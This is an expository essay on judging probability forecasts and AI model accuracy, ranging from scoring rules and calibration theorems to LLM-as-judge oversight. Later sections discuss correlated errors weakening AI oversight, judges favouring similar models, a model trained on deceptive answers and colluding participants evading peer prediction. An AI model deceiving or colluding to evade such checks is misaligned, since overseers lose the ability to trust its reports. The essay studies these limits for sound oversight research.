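Statisticians now usually measure the accuracy of probabilities with a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that a forecaster expects to be smallest if she announces the probability she actually believes. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who is 70% confident of rain and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she said 90% instead, she would expect a larger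 penalty of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

If it in fact rains on 90% of such days, saying 70% earns an average penalty of 0.13 and saying 90% earns 0.09. So her estimate of her own score was wrong, and so was her ranking of the two forecasts. In general, if the event has probability p and she announces q,

expected penalty = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so a forecaster who uses her own probability as p will always calculate that no other forecast has a better expected score than hers. A rival who is 90% confident will expect to beat her by 0.04, just as she expects to beat him by 0.04, and they can find out who is right only by observing the weather.

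Some penalties give a forecaster a reason to misstate her confidence. If the penalty were the plain difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who is 70% confident would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would expect to do better by exaggerating. Developers usually train language models to predict text with a logarithmic penalty, which is proper, meaning that it gives no such incentive. If we use a model's own probabilities for the next word to calculate the expected penalty, no other probabilities would score better. This is as true of a badly trained model as of a good one.

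A forecaster can prove some of her forecasts inaccurate without checking the weather. Suppose she gives rain a probability of 70% and no rain a probability of 50%. Under the Brier score, her total penalty for the two forecasts is 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. Forecasts of 60% and 40% would reduce the penalty to 0.32 or 0.72, so they are better whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that, under this score, probabilities that break the laws of probability can always be replaced by ones that do better whatever happens, while probabilities that obey the laws never can. Statisticians call probabilities that obey the laws *coherent*, which is a stricter requirement than consistency between answers. Coherence rules out some bad forecasts but not all of them, since a forecaster who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent.

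### Expecting to be calibrated

Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) proves that a Bayesian forecaster must be certain (give probability 1) that her record will prove well calibrated in the long run. The forecaster announces a probability of rain each evening after seeing the outcomes of all her earlier forecasts. Being *Bayesian* means that she starts with probabilities for every possible course of the weather (her *prior*) and updates them by the laws of probability as evidence comes in. If she says 30% on infinitely many days, she must be certain that the share of those days with rain will approach 30%. She must be equally certain of being calibrated on any other set of days that she could pick out the evening before, such as Mondays or days after rain.

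The theorem holds because she has already used everything she knows in making each forecast. When she says 30%, she expects the difference between the outcome and her forecast to average zero. If yesterday's difference helped her predict today's, she would have adjusted today's forecast, so she treats the differences as uncorrelated, which means they tend to cancel. She therefore expects their average over n days to have a typical size of at most 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point after 10,000 days.

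Suppose that each evening a Bayesian forecaster names a temperature that she thinks tomorrow's maximum in Denver is as likely to exceed as not, and that the maximum exceeded it on 80 of the last 100 days. By her own probabilities, the chance of this happening at least that often was less than one in a billion. But she already knew her record when she chose tonight's figure, so she still has to give it a 50% chance of being exceeded. If she decides that her figures run low and raises tonight's, she departs from her prior. Dawid concluded that a Bayesian who uses her record to correct such forecasts is being incoherent.

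Dawid found this hard to accept, since no realistic forecaster is so sure of herself, and a sensible person shouldn't give probability zero to something that might well happen. He noted that the difficulty disappears for a constructed statistical system, such as a program that diagnoses patients, because its users apply it tentatively and modify or drop it once its predictions conflict with what happens. He thought people should treat their own probabilities the same way, even if that made them incoherent. This seems clearly right for trained systems, whose users, unlike Dawid's forecaster, don't have to share the system's certainty.

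Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but did not find it alarming. In his published comment on Dawid, he pointed out that it requires a person to write down probabilities for every future observation and discovery, which no one could do. Someone who had done so would already have decided how to respond to a bad record, so it isn't obvious why seeing one should change her mind. The theorem also concerns an infinite run of forecasts, and a finite record proves nothing about that.

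The forecaster's certainty is correct if her prior allows for the way the weather works. Suppose she assumes that each day has the same unknown chance of rain, independent of other days, and starts with no preference among the possible chances. After r rainy days out of n, she will forecast (r + 1)/(n + 2). If her assumption is true, she will be calibrated. Now suppose rainy and dry days alternate. Her forecasts approach 50%, and half the days are rainy, so her overall record looks calibrated. But it never rains the day after rain, and she still forecasts about 50% for those days. She had assigned probability zero to a failure of this kind.

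Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that no prior is calibrated on every sequence of weather, answering a question Dawid had raised. He let the chance of rain depend on the forecast, so that a forecast of 30% goes with an 80% chance of rain and a forecast of 80% goes with a 20% chance. In a simpler example, it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%. The forecaster's Brier penalty is then at least 0.25 every day, so she never does better than someone who always says 50%. Weather doesn't respond to forecasts (although loan applicants respond to lending models), but the proof only requires that such a sequence of days be possible. A rival who knew her method could predict that sequence perfectly.

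Oakes's argument assumes that a forecaster's method fully determines each forecast. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who chooses her forecasts partly at random can be calibrated in the long run against any sequence of outcomes, even if an opponent who knows her method but not her random draws chooses the weather. This method requires no knowledge of weather, so good long-run calibration doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about it.

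### Certain of converging on the truth

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013; "orgulity" is an old word for pride) objects to the related theorem that a Bayesian must be certain of reaching the truth as evidence accumulates. Suppose a learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether every digit from some point on will be 0. No finite stretch of digits settles the question. Belot calls a prior *open-minded* if, whatever the learner has seen, some further digits would put the probability of "yes" at one half or more and others would put it below one half.

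Any open-minded prior fails on some sequences of digits. Suppose the learner sees 0s until its probability for "yes" reaches one half, then digits that bring it below one half, then 0s again, and so on forever. The learner will change its mind infinitely often, yet by the convergence theorem it gave this outcome a probability of zero before it saw the first digit. Changing the prior to handle these sequences only makes it fail on others.

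Belot also argues that failure is typical in a topological sense, which can be explained with a game. Two players take turns extending a sequence, each adding as many digits as they like. A set of sequences is typical if the second player can always force the finished sequence into it. Against an open-minded learner, she can force failure by adding enough digits on each turn to make the learner change its mind twice. By the same standard, every Bayesian forecaster fails to be calibrated on typical sequences, even if calibration only requires forecasts to be right on average, both on days when they are at least 50% and on days when they are lower. So banning open-minded priors wouldn't remove the problem.

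*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, 2018) replies that this standard of typicality defeats itself. If a coin is fair, the share of heads almost certainly approaches one half, but the sequences in which it does so are atypical in Belot's sense. Anyone who believes that a coin is fair is therefore certain that something atypical will happen. A learner who gave every atypical set probability zero would have to be certain that the share of heads will keep returning to nearly 0% and nearly 100% forever, which is hardly modest. The paper proposes that modest investigators are those who resolve their disagreements by responding to shared evidence.

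Their criticism of the topological standard is convincing. But their alternative draws on a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in which investigators come to agree only if they start out agreeing about which events have probability zero. If they all wrongly give the same event probability zero, they will all make the same mistake.

Other replies change the theory of probability. Ordinary probability is *countably additive*, meaning that the probability of one of an infinite list of exclusive events occurring is the sum of their probabilities. Without this rule, there can be a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which each ticket has probability zero but some ticket is certain to win. Adam Elga, and later Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, dropped the rule so that a Bayesian could give some probability to never finding the truth. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that the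 probabilities they recommend can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis, which is arguably worse than not converging at all. Brian Weatherson would instead let the learner hold imprecise probabilities.

Simon Huttegger argues in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* that most of the worry goes away if one considers learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. This is useful to anyone judging a real system, because the failures in Belot's example appear only in an infinite sequence.

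Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* shows where Belot's objection applies. For several kinds of question that are close to being answerable by finitely many observations, a Bayesian's success is typical even in Belot's topological sense, but every sufficiently complex kind includes questions on which it isn't. The paper also explains that the convergence theorem shows that someone committed to coherent probabilities can't also be a sceptic about learning from experience. The theorem was never meant to give a guarantee from a third person's standpoint, so an observer who hears that a learner is certain of reaching the truth learns only that the learner is coherent.

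### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, suggest that a learner can't prove its accuracy without relying on a prior. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. A learner has tasted six kinds, all of them bad, and has to predict whether the other two are bad.

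The two untasted kinds can have four combinations of tastes, all compatible with the six bad bowls. The table gives the number of correct predictions, out of two, for three methods.

| True taste of the two untasted kinds | Predicts bad, bad | Predicts good, good | Predicts bad, good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, bad | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bad, good | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Good, bad | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Good, good | 0 | 2 | 1 |
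| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The learner who expects the pattern to continue gets one of the two untasted kinds right on average. So do the learner who expects it to reverse and the one who predicts bad and good. The same holds whatever the six tasted bowls were like, so across all 256 ways of assigning tastes to the eight kinds, every method gets half the untasted kinds right on average. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. In his view, *cross-validation*, which means picking the method that does best on held-back examples, has no more formal justification than picking the one that does worst.

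The weak point is the averaging. Giving all 256 assignments equal weight isn't neutral, because it means that after six bad bowls, or six million in a larger example, the chance that the next new kind is bad is still 50%. Critics of the theorem described this as a universe in which learning is impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that Wolpert must justify assuming such a universe, and that his opponents needn't prove that some other weighting is the true one.

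A weaker conclusion, which needs no averaging, is that for any method that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and another method does well. Oakes's weather is one such situation for a Bayesian forecaster. So no method that works from data alone can succeed in every situation where some method can.

Many standard algorithms, however, also take a *model* as input, which here means a set of candidate rules or a prior over them, not the finished system. Suppose the developer supplies eight rules for oatmeal: the two that give every bowl the same taste and the six that make taste depend on a single feature. The algorithm picks the rule that fits the examples best. With 1,000 random examples, Hoeffding's bound puts every rule's score within 5.4 points of its accuracy, with 95% confidence. The chosen rule scored at least as well as the most accurate rule in the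 set, so its accuracy can be at most 10.7 points lower (twice the unrounded margin). An algorithm that picked the worst-fitting rule would have no such guarantee. This lets Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain why fitting the data is better than misfitting it while accepting the weaker no-free-lunch result.

The guarantee is relative to the best of the eight rules. If a bowl is good exactly when it is either hot or smelly but not both, and all kinds of bowl are equally common, each of the eight rules is right half the time. The algorithm will meet its guarantee with a rule that is no better than a coin toss. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the general point that there is no absolute justification for any such model. Someone has to choose the model and have reasons for the choice.

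The reasons for an assumption may come from earlier learning, which relied on assumptions of its own. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that all learning from experience assumes that nature is uniform, and that any argument from experience for this assumption would be circular. The philosopher Elliott Sober found an error in this reasoning. Even if every inference needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but not the same mother. A developer can therefore defend a particular assumption about oatmeal without defending the uniformity of nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this replaces Hume's circle with a possible regress, and they don't claim to have ended it.

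Deep neural networks search families of rules too rich for a bound of this kind to be useful. The developer's assumptions are also mostly implicit in the network's design, the training procedure and the choice of text, so they are harder to state, let alone defend.

### Following the predictors with the best record

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz tried to answer Hume without assuming anything about nature. His *meta-induction*, set out most fully in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), is a method for making predictions from the forecasts of others. In each round, several predictors, which can be scientists, astrologers or programs, forecast an event. The meta-inductivist combines their forecasts into her own, and then everyone learns what happened.

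Simply copying whoever has the best record can go badly wrong. Suppose there are two predictors, and in each round the current leader happens to be wrong and the other right. After 100 rounds the copier has been wrong 100 times, but the two predictors have shared 100 errors between them, so one of them has at most 50. Schurz's meta-inductivist instead takes a weighted average of the forecasts and gives more weight to predictors with better records. In one standard version from machine learning, a predictor's weight shrinks exponentially as its penalties accumulate. With m predictors, a number of rounds n fixed in advance, and a penalty such as the Brier score, her record satisfies

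her average penalty ≤ best predictor's average penalty + √(ln m / 2n)

With ten predictors and 1,000 rounds, the added term is 0.034. If the best predictor averages 0.05, the learner will average at most 0.084, and the added term shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The proof makes no assumption about the sequence of events, so it holds even if an opponent chooses the events.

This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. Under Wolpert's equal weighting of all possible sequences, meta-induction does no better on average than its rivals. Its advantage is that it doesn't fall far behind the best predictor whose forecasts it can use on any sequence, whereas an astrologer or a fixed method can. The forecaster from the previous section who expects every pattern to reverse would quickly lose his weight in meta-induction's weighted average, however confident he was in his next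 forecast.

Schurz then adds the empirical premise that ordinary induction has so far had a better record than the alternatives, so meta-induction favours it. He argues that this isn't circular, because the case for meta-induction was a mathematical proof. In a 2020 paper, Tom Sterkenburg judged that the argument comes remarkably close to justifying induction, though only to justifying reliance on it for now, since another method could overtake it.

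Even a complete success would fall well short of proving reliability. The theorem compares the meta-inductivist only with *accessible* predictors, those whose forecasts she can see. If they all do as badly as one that always forecasts 50%, which gives a penalty of 0.25, she may do slightly worse than that. A school that combined several marking systems in this way could expect marks nearly as good as the best system's, but if all of them misread problems about sharing, so would the combination. She also has to learn the outcome of each round, so the school would need a teacher to keep supplying correct marks. The guarantee covers only how the combined system has done on work the teacher has already marked.

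### Trusting one's own proofs

A learner might hope to do better in mathematics, where it can prove things rather than guess them. A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules of proof precise enough for a program to check any proof. One example is Peano arithmetic, a standard system for reasoning about whole numbers. Such systems can also express claims about proofs, including their own, because one can encode proofs as numbers.

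Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind, meaning one that never proves a contradiction, can't prove its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb proved something more general. Suppose the system proves, for some statement P, "if P is provable, then P is true", where "provable" means provable in that same system. Then the system also proves P itself. So it can certify its own proofs of P in advance only if it already proves P.

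The proof uses Gödel's methods to construct a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too. The system can also verify a proof of L, so "L is provable" is provable, and putting the two together gives a proof of P.
2. The system can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
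3. By assumption, it also proves "if P is provable, then P is true". Combining this with step 2 gives "if L is provable, then P".
4. That is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L. It can therefore prove that L is provable, and by step 3 it proves P.

Gödel's result follows from taking P to be "0 = 1". A system that proved its own consistency would prove that "0 = 1" is not provable, and therefore, trivially, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1.

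An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency, so a system's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to trust it. Similarly, a log of 100 cases in which a marking model confirmed its own marks is no reason to trust the model. Mathematicians can prove the consistency of Peano arithmetic in a stronger system, such as standard set theory, but they then have to trust the stronger system.

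In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a practical problem that follows from Löb's theorem. They considered a program that replaces itself with a new version only if it can prove that the new version's actions will be safe. If the new version acts on whatever it proves from the same axioms, the old version has to prove that those proofs can be trusted, and Löb's theorem prevents it from doing that in general. This limit applies to ideal reasoners that act only on what they can prove, which language models don't do.

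### Probabilities for unproved statements

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, examines what such a reasoner could achieve with probabilities instead of proofs. It describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them daily as a separate process supplies more theorems. Ordinary probability theory gives little guidance here, because a coherent reasoner must already assign probability 1 to every provable statement, however long its proof.

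"Logical Induction" tests a learner's probabilities by treating them as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so at a probability of 70% it costs 70 cents. A *trader* is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell, with a limit on its computing time that grows with the number of days. The prices pass the test if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose statements such as "the millionth digit of π is 7", priced before anyone has calculated the digit, kept costing 5 cents while one in ten turned out true. A trader could then make unlimited profits by buying them all. Prices that pass the test can't allow this indefinitely, so they end up near 10 cents if no quick program can find a better pattern in the digits.

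Garrabrant and his co-authors construct a program that passes this test. It simulates more and more traders, limits what each can lose, and then finds prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit. Such prices exist because each trader's orders must change smoothly with the price.

They prove that any program that passes, which they call a *logical inductor*, is accurate in several ways in the long run. Its probabilities converge, and in the limit they are coherent. It also has a form of calibration. Suppose you use a quick enough rule to pick out statements that it gives probabilities near 70% and that are eventually proved or disproved. The share that are true will come arbitrarily close to 70% again and again, though it may drift in between. Dawid's Bayesian couldn't correct her forecasts from her record without becoming incoherent, but a logical inductor isn't coherent on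 any particular day, so it has room to learn from its mistakes.

A logical inductor can also trust itself to a limited degree. If it reasons from Peano arithmetic, then on day n it gives a probability close to 1 to the statement that no proof of up to n symbols leads to a contradiction. This holds even when the limit on proof length grows much faster than n. But its probability that there is no contradiction of any length settles strictly between 0 and 1. This is consistent with Gödel's theorem, because giving each finite claim a high probability doesn't prove the unlimited one. A logical inductor also roughly trusts its later probabilities. If it learns that it will give a statement a probability of at least 70% at some later date, it gives the statement about 70% or more now.

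These guarantees don't apply to any particular day. The price test would still hold if one replaced the first billion days of prices with nonsense, so a user can't tell from the theorems whether today's probabilities are any good. The program is also far too slow to run on interesting problems. The traders can make money only because the separate process eventually supplies proofs that decide which shares pay out, and no such process exists for most questions people ask language models.

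## How much can be known about accuracy without an answer key?

A teacher who uses models to mark homework but has no answer key can work only from the solutions, the models' verdicts and perhaps some older work that someone has already checked. How much she can infer about the models' accuracy depends mostly on what she is willing to assume.

### The same data, two accuracies

Suppose she checked 200 solutions last year. Half were correct, and 90 of the 100 correct ones were tidy, compared with 30 of the 100 incorrect ones. A crude model marks every tidy solution as correct and every untidy one as incorrect, so it was right about 160 of the 200, or 80%. This year she has 100 unchecked solutions, and 84 of them are tidy.

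She might assume that her pupils have improved but that correct and incorrect solutions are each tidy as often as before. Then 90 of the new solutions must be correct, because 90% of 90 plus 30% of 10 gives the 84 tidy solutions, and the model is right about 88 of the 100. Statisticians call this *label shift*. Or she might assume that tidy solutions are still correct 75% of the time and untidy ones still incorrect 87.5% of the time, as they were last year, and that only the mix of tidy and untidy work has changed. The model is then right about 63 tidy solutions and 14 untidy ones, or 77 in total. This is *covariate shift*. Both assumptions fit everything she has seen. If she assumes neither, the model's accuracy on the new work could be anything from 0% to 100%.

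Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this problem is general. Their tester knows the old distribution perfectly, including the labels, and knows exactly which new cases come up, but not their labels. Without assumptions about the model or the change, she can work out the model's accuracy on the new cases only if her information already determines how likely each label is for every new case.

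A method that could find the accuracy of any model without an answer key would also reveal the answers. Someone could apply it to two models that mark solutions identically except for the tidy ones, which one model marks all correct and the other all incorrect. The gap between their accuracies would reveal what share of the tidy solutions are correct. So estimating accuracy in general is as hard as building the best possible marker. Any method that predicts accuracy from unlabelled cases relies on an assumption, often unstated, about how the new cases differ from the old.

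Some of these assumptions work well in practice. Garg and colleagues use labelled cases to find the confidence threshold at which the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. If a model is right about 80% of the old cases, 80% of its confidence scores on those cases exceed the threshold. If only 65% of its scores on new cases exceed the same threshold, the method estimates an accuracy of 65%. In experiments, mostly on images, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But Garg and colleagues point out that it must fail on some kinds of shift, such as when a model makes more mistakes on new material without becoming less confident.

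### What disagreement proves

With a second model, the teacher can set limits on accuracy without assuming anything about shifts. Suppose two models each mark the same 100 solutions as correct or incorrect, and they differ on 20. Exactly one model is wrong on each of those 20, so they make at least 20 errors between them and can't both be more than 90% accurate. The total could be as high as 180, because both models could be wrong on all 80 solutions where they agree. Their accuracies are at most 20 points apart, since they do equally well on those 80. If the models agree on all 100, they have the same accuracy, but it could be anything from 0% to 100%.

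*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to any number of judges and any fixed list of possible answers. The simplest version of the method needs only a tally of how often each judge gave each answer. Suppose a model marks 4 of 10 solutions correct and 6 incorrect. Before anyone sees the marks, there are 286 possible combinations of how many solutions are really correct and how many of each kind the model gets right. The tally leaves 35 of them possible. If 7 solutions are really correct, for example, the model can be right about at most 7 of the 10, because it marked only 4 as correct and so must have marked at least 3 correct solutions as incorrect.

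He uses this to build what he calls a no-knowledge alarm. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and a program checks every possible composition of the answer key. If none would let all the judges meet the minimum, the alarm goes off. The alarm gives no false positives, as long as the questions have right answers and the program computes correctly.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, demonstrates the alarm on 25 pairs of chatbot replies. For each pair, two judges, the language model GPT-4 and a panel of the researchers who had built the test set, could prefer the first reply, prefer the second or call a tie. By his count, the panel preferred the first reply 5 times and the second 10 times, and called 10 ties. GPT-4 preferred the first reply 4 times and the second 18 times, and called 3 ties.

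Suppose the user requires both judges to be right about more than two-thirds of the pairs of each type. GPT-4 can meet this requirement only if the first reply is really better in at most 5 pairs and at most 4 pairs are real ties. The panel can meet it only if the second reply is really better in at most 14 pairs. These limits add up to 23 pairs, but there are 25, so at least one judge must fail the requirement.

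Corrada-Emmanuel reports a stronger result, that the alarm goes off at any threshold above 46%. This seems to be a mistake, because if the first reply were better in 6 pairs and the second in 15, with 4 ties, both judges could be right about at least two-thirds of each type. The method is sound, but its bounds can be loose. When he compared GPT-4's judgments with a key made from other human experts' votes, GPT-4 was right about only 14% of the ties, far lower than anyone could prove from the tallies. Also, 25 pairs are too few to show how often the alarm would be useful.

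The alarm also doesn't identify which judge is at fault. Corrada-Emmanuel compares it to a smoke alarm, which doesn't show what is burning. A user can enter a proposed answer key as if it were another judge, but if the alarm then goes off, the key may be what's wrong. The alarm doesn't go off when all the judges give the same wrong answers.

### Three independent judges

To get an estimate rather than a bound, a tester has to assume something about how the judges' errors are related. Suppose models A, B and C answer a large set of yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Each model is equally accurate on both halves. Their errors are *independent*, which means that a mistake by one of them makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. Call their unknown accuracies a, b and c. Models A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

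share of questions on which A and B agree = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

This is easier to use if we replace each accuracy with the model's edge over guessing, which is 2a − 1 for model A. The edge is 1 for a model that is always right, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. The equation then becomes

2 × (share on which A and B agree) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Suppose that A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products of their edges are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.32 and dividing by 0.24 cancels the edges of B and C and leaves the square of A's edge, which is 0.64. So A's edge is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives edges of 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, or accuracies of 80% and 70%.

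However, 0.64 has two square roots, so A's edge could also be −0.8. The three accuracies would then be 10%, 20% and 30%, and the models would agree with one another as often as before. Adding questions doesn't show which set of accuracies is right, because reversing every model's answers leaves the pattern of agreement unchanged. With only two models, the tester could infer even less, since 74% agreement fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 100% and 74%.

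Only outside information can exclude the second solution, but a small amount can provide strong evidence against it. Suppose the tester works out one question herself and finds that all three models got it right. The probability of that result is 50.4% under the higher accuracies (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) and 0.6% under the lower ones, so it multiplies the odds in favor of the higher accuracies by 84.

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene described a procedure for estimating doctors' error rates when nobody knew the patients' true condition. It starts from a guess at the true answers, such as the majority view, and uses that guess to estimate each doctor's error rate. It then revises the answers by giving more weight to the better doctors, and repeats. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, note that this procedure may settle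 on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. They prove guarantees for a different calculation, which also works when one true answer is more common than the other and when a judge is better at one kind of question than the other. Its typical error halves each time the number of questions quadruples. They still assume that the judges' errors are independent and that more than half of the judges do better than chance. Without an assumption like the second, they couldn't choose between the two possible solutions.

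Facts about how categories fit together can sometimes replace the assumption that most judges beat chance. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, studied programs that sort noun phrases from the web into categories such as cities and animals. They used rules such as "nothing is both a city and an animal" and "every cat is an animal", which require outside knowledge of the categories but no correct answers for particular phrases. If one program labels a phrase a city and another labels it an animal, the first rule implies that at least one of them is wrong. The second solution requires reversing all the answers, which can break this rule. A phrase such as "Tuesday", which the programs had put in neither category, would become both a city and an animal. On two sets of category problems drawn from over half a million phrases, using such rules reduced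 the error in the estimated error rates by a third or more compared with the next best method.

### When judges make the same mistakes

The three-judge method fails badly if the judges' errors aren't independent. Three copies of a model that is 70% accurate always agree, so each product of edges is 1 and the method scores all three at 100%. A mixed panel can be worse. Suppose A and B are copies of one model, C is an unrelated model, and all three are 70% accurate. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C on 58% of questions. The method then scores A and B at 100% and C at 58%, so it underrates the only judge whose errors are independent of the others'.

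Different language models have learned from similar text by similar methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the other, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. But two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong.

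The errors of more accurate models were also more alike, even after allowing for company and design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models: similarity to other developers' models of comparable accuracy rose with accuracy. Their measure of similarity corrects for accuracy, because two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions, so plain agreement makes good models look similar. The measure subtracts the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach, then divides the result by its largest possible value. It gives 0 to independent models and 1 to identical ones.

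Some of this similarity may not come from shared training. Models will pick a tempting wrong option for the same reason students do. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case all the models that give the right answer appear to make the same mistake. Errors in the key should affect the best models most, because those models make few real mistakes, so these errors may explain part of the trend. Whatever causes the shared errors, for someone without an answer key, agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

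One can estimate how much weaker with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then

number of independent judges they are worth = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation, r, was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. If r stays the same, the formula cannot exceed 1/r, so a thousand such judges would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

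Kohli calculated that a majority vote of the nine judges would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. The actual vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time, but would have been right nearly always if the errors had been independent. Neither Dawid and Skene's method nor a vote weighted by accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the judges' "errors" are minority opinions, and their errors may be less correlated on questions with clearer answers.

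Later studies also found that models share errors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of accuracy. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two systems, the difference was statistically significant only if they ignored the shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Using a different type of judge doesn't seem to be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident mistakes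 of a specialised grading model, though some of these may reflect conventions that the human raters never wrote down.

Kohli and the Colombian study identified the best model by scoring all of them against an answer key. A tester without a key can't do this, so their results don't show that the tester should replace the panel with its best member. Hossain and colleagues recommend first checking a small set of trusted examples to learn which judges are accurate and which mistakes they share.

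Shared errors also distort the scores that one model gives another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, models less accurate than the judge scored too high, because wrong answers that matched the judge's own counted as correct. More accurate models scored too low. Goel and colleagues had a large Alibaba model judge free-form answers. It rated a smaller Alibaba model at 71% and a Meta model at 67%, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, marked against a key, the Alibaba model scored 41% and the Meta model 51%. All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy.

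### Peer prediction

Economists have faced a related problem with people, such as product reviewers whose ratings nobody will check. *Peer prediction* pays each person according to how well their report helps predict other people's reports. This is meant to make honest, careful reports earn the most, since other honest people are reacting to the same product.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert although it may be very weak, estimates how probable one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading a different participant's answer. The participant whose answer it read earns

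score = log(probability after reading) − log(probability before reading)

If the answer raises the expert's estimate from 50% to 80%, its author earns 0.47, and if it lowers the estimate to 25%, the author loses 0.69. Every participant takes each role in turn, and the scores average out over the rounds. A participant that always writes the same thing earns nothing, because its answers don't change the expert's estimates. This is an advantage over simple agreement, which can reward a participant for always giving the most popular answer.

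Qiu and colleagues prove that if every participant answers honestly and every expert reports its real probabilities, none of them can expect to gain by being the only one to change. They are also rewarded at least as well as in any other stable outcome. The proof assumes that participants and experts start with the same probabilities for how everyone's answers fit together, which is clearly unrealistic for models with different training. A second theorem allows different starting probabilities if there are many participants and experts, all drawn from the same population, and their probabilities don't differ too much. Honesty is then only approximately the best policy. Neither theorem covers participants who cooperate to deceive.

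In the theorems, "honest" means that participants report the answer they have, whether or not it is true. If all the participants have picked up the false saying that lightning never strikes twice, their honest answers about lightning will still predict one another very well. The scores also can't detect whether every participant has swapped yes and no, because if the expert knew about the swap, each answer would be just as informative about the others. The three-judge method has the same ambiguity.

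The experiments covered 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, and the researchers used the answer keys only to measure the results. In the training experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to favour the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

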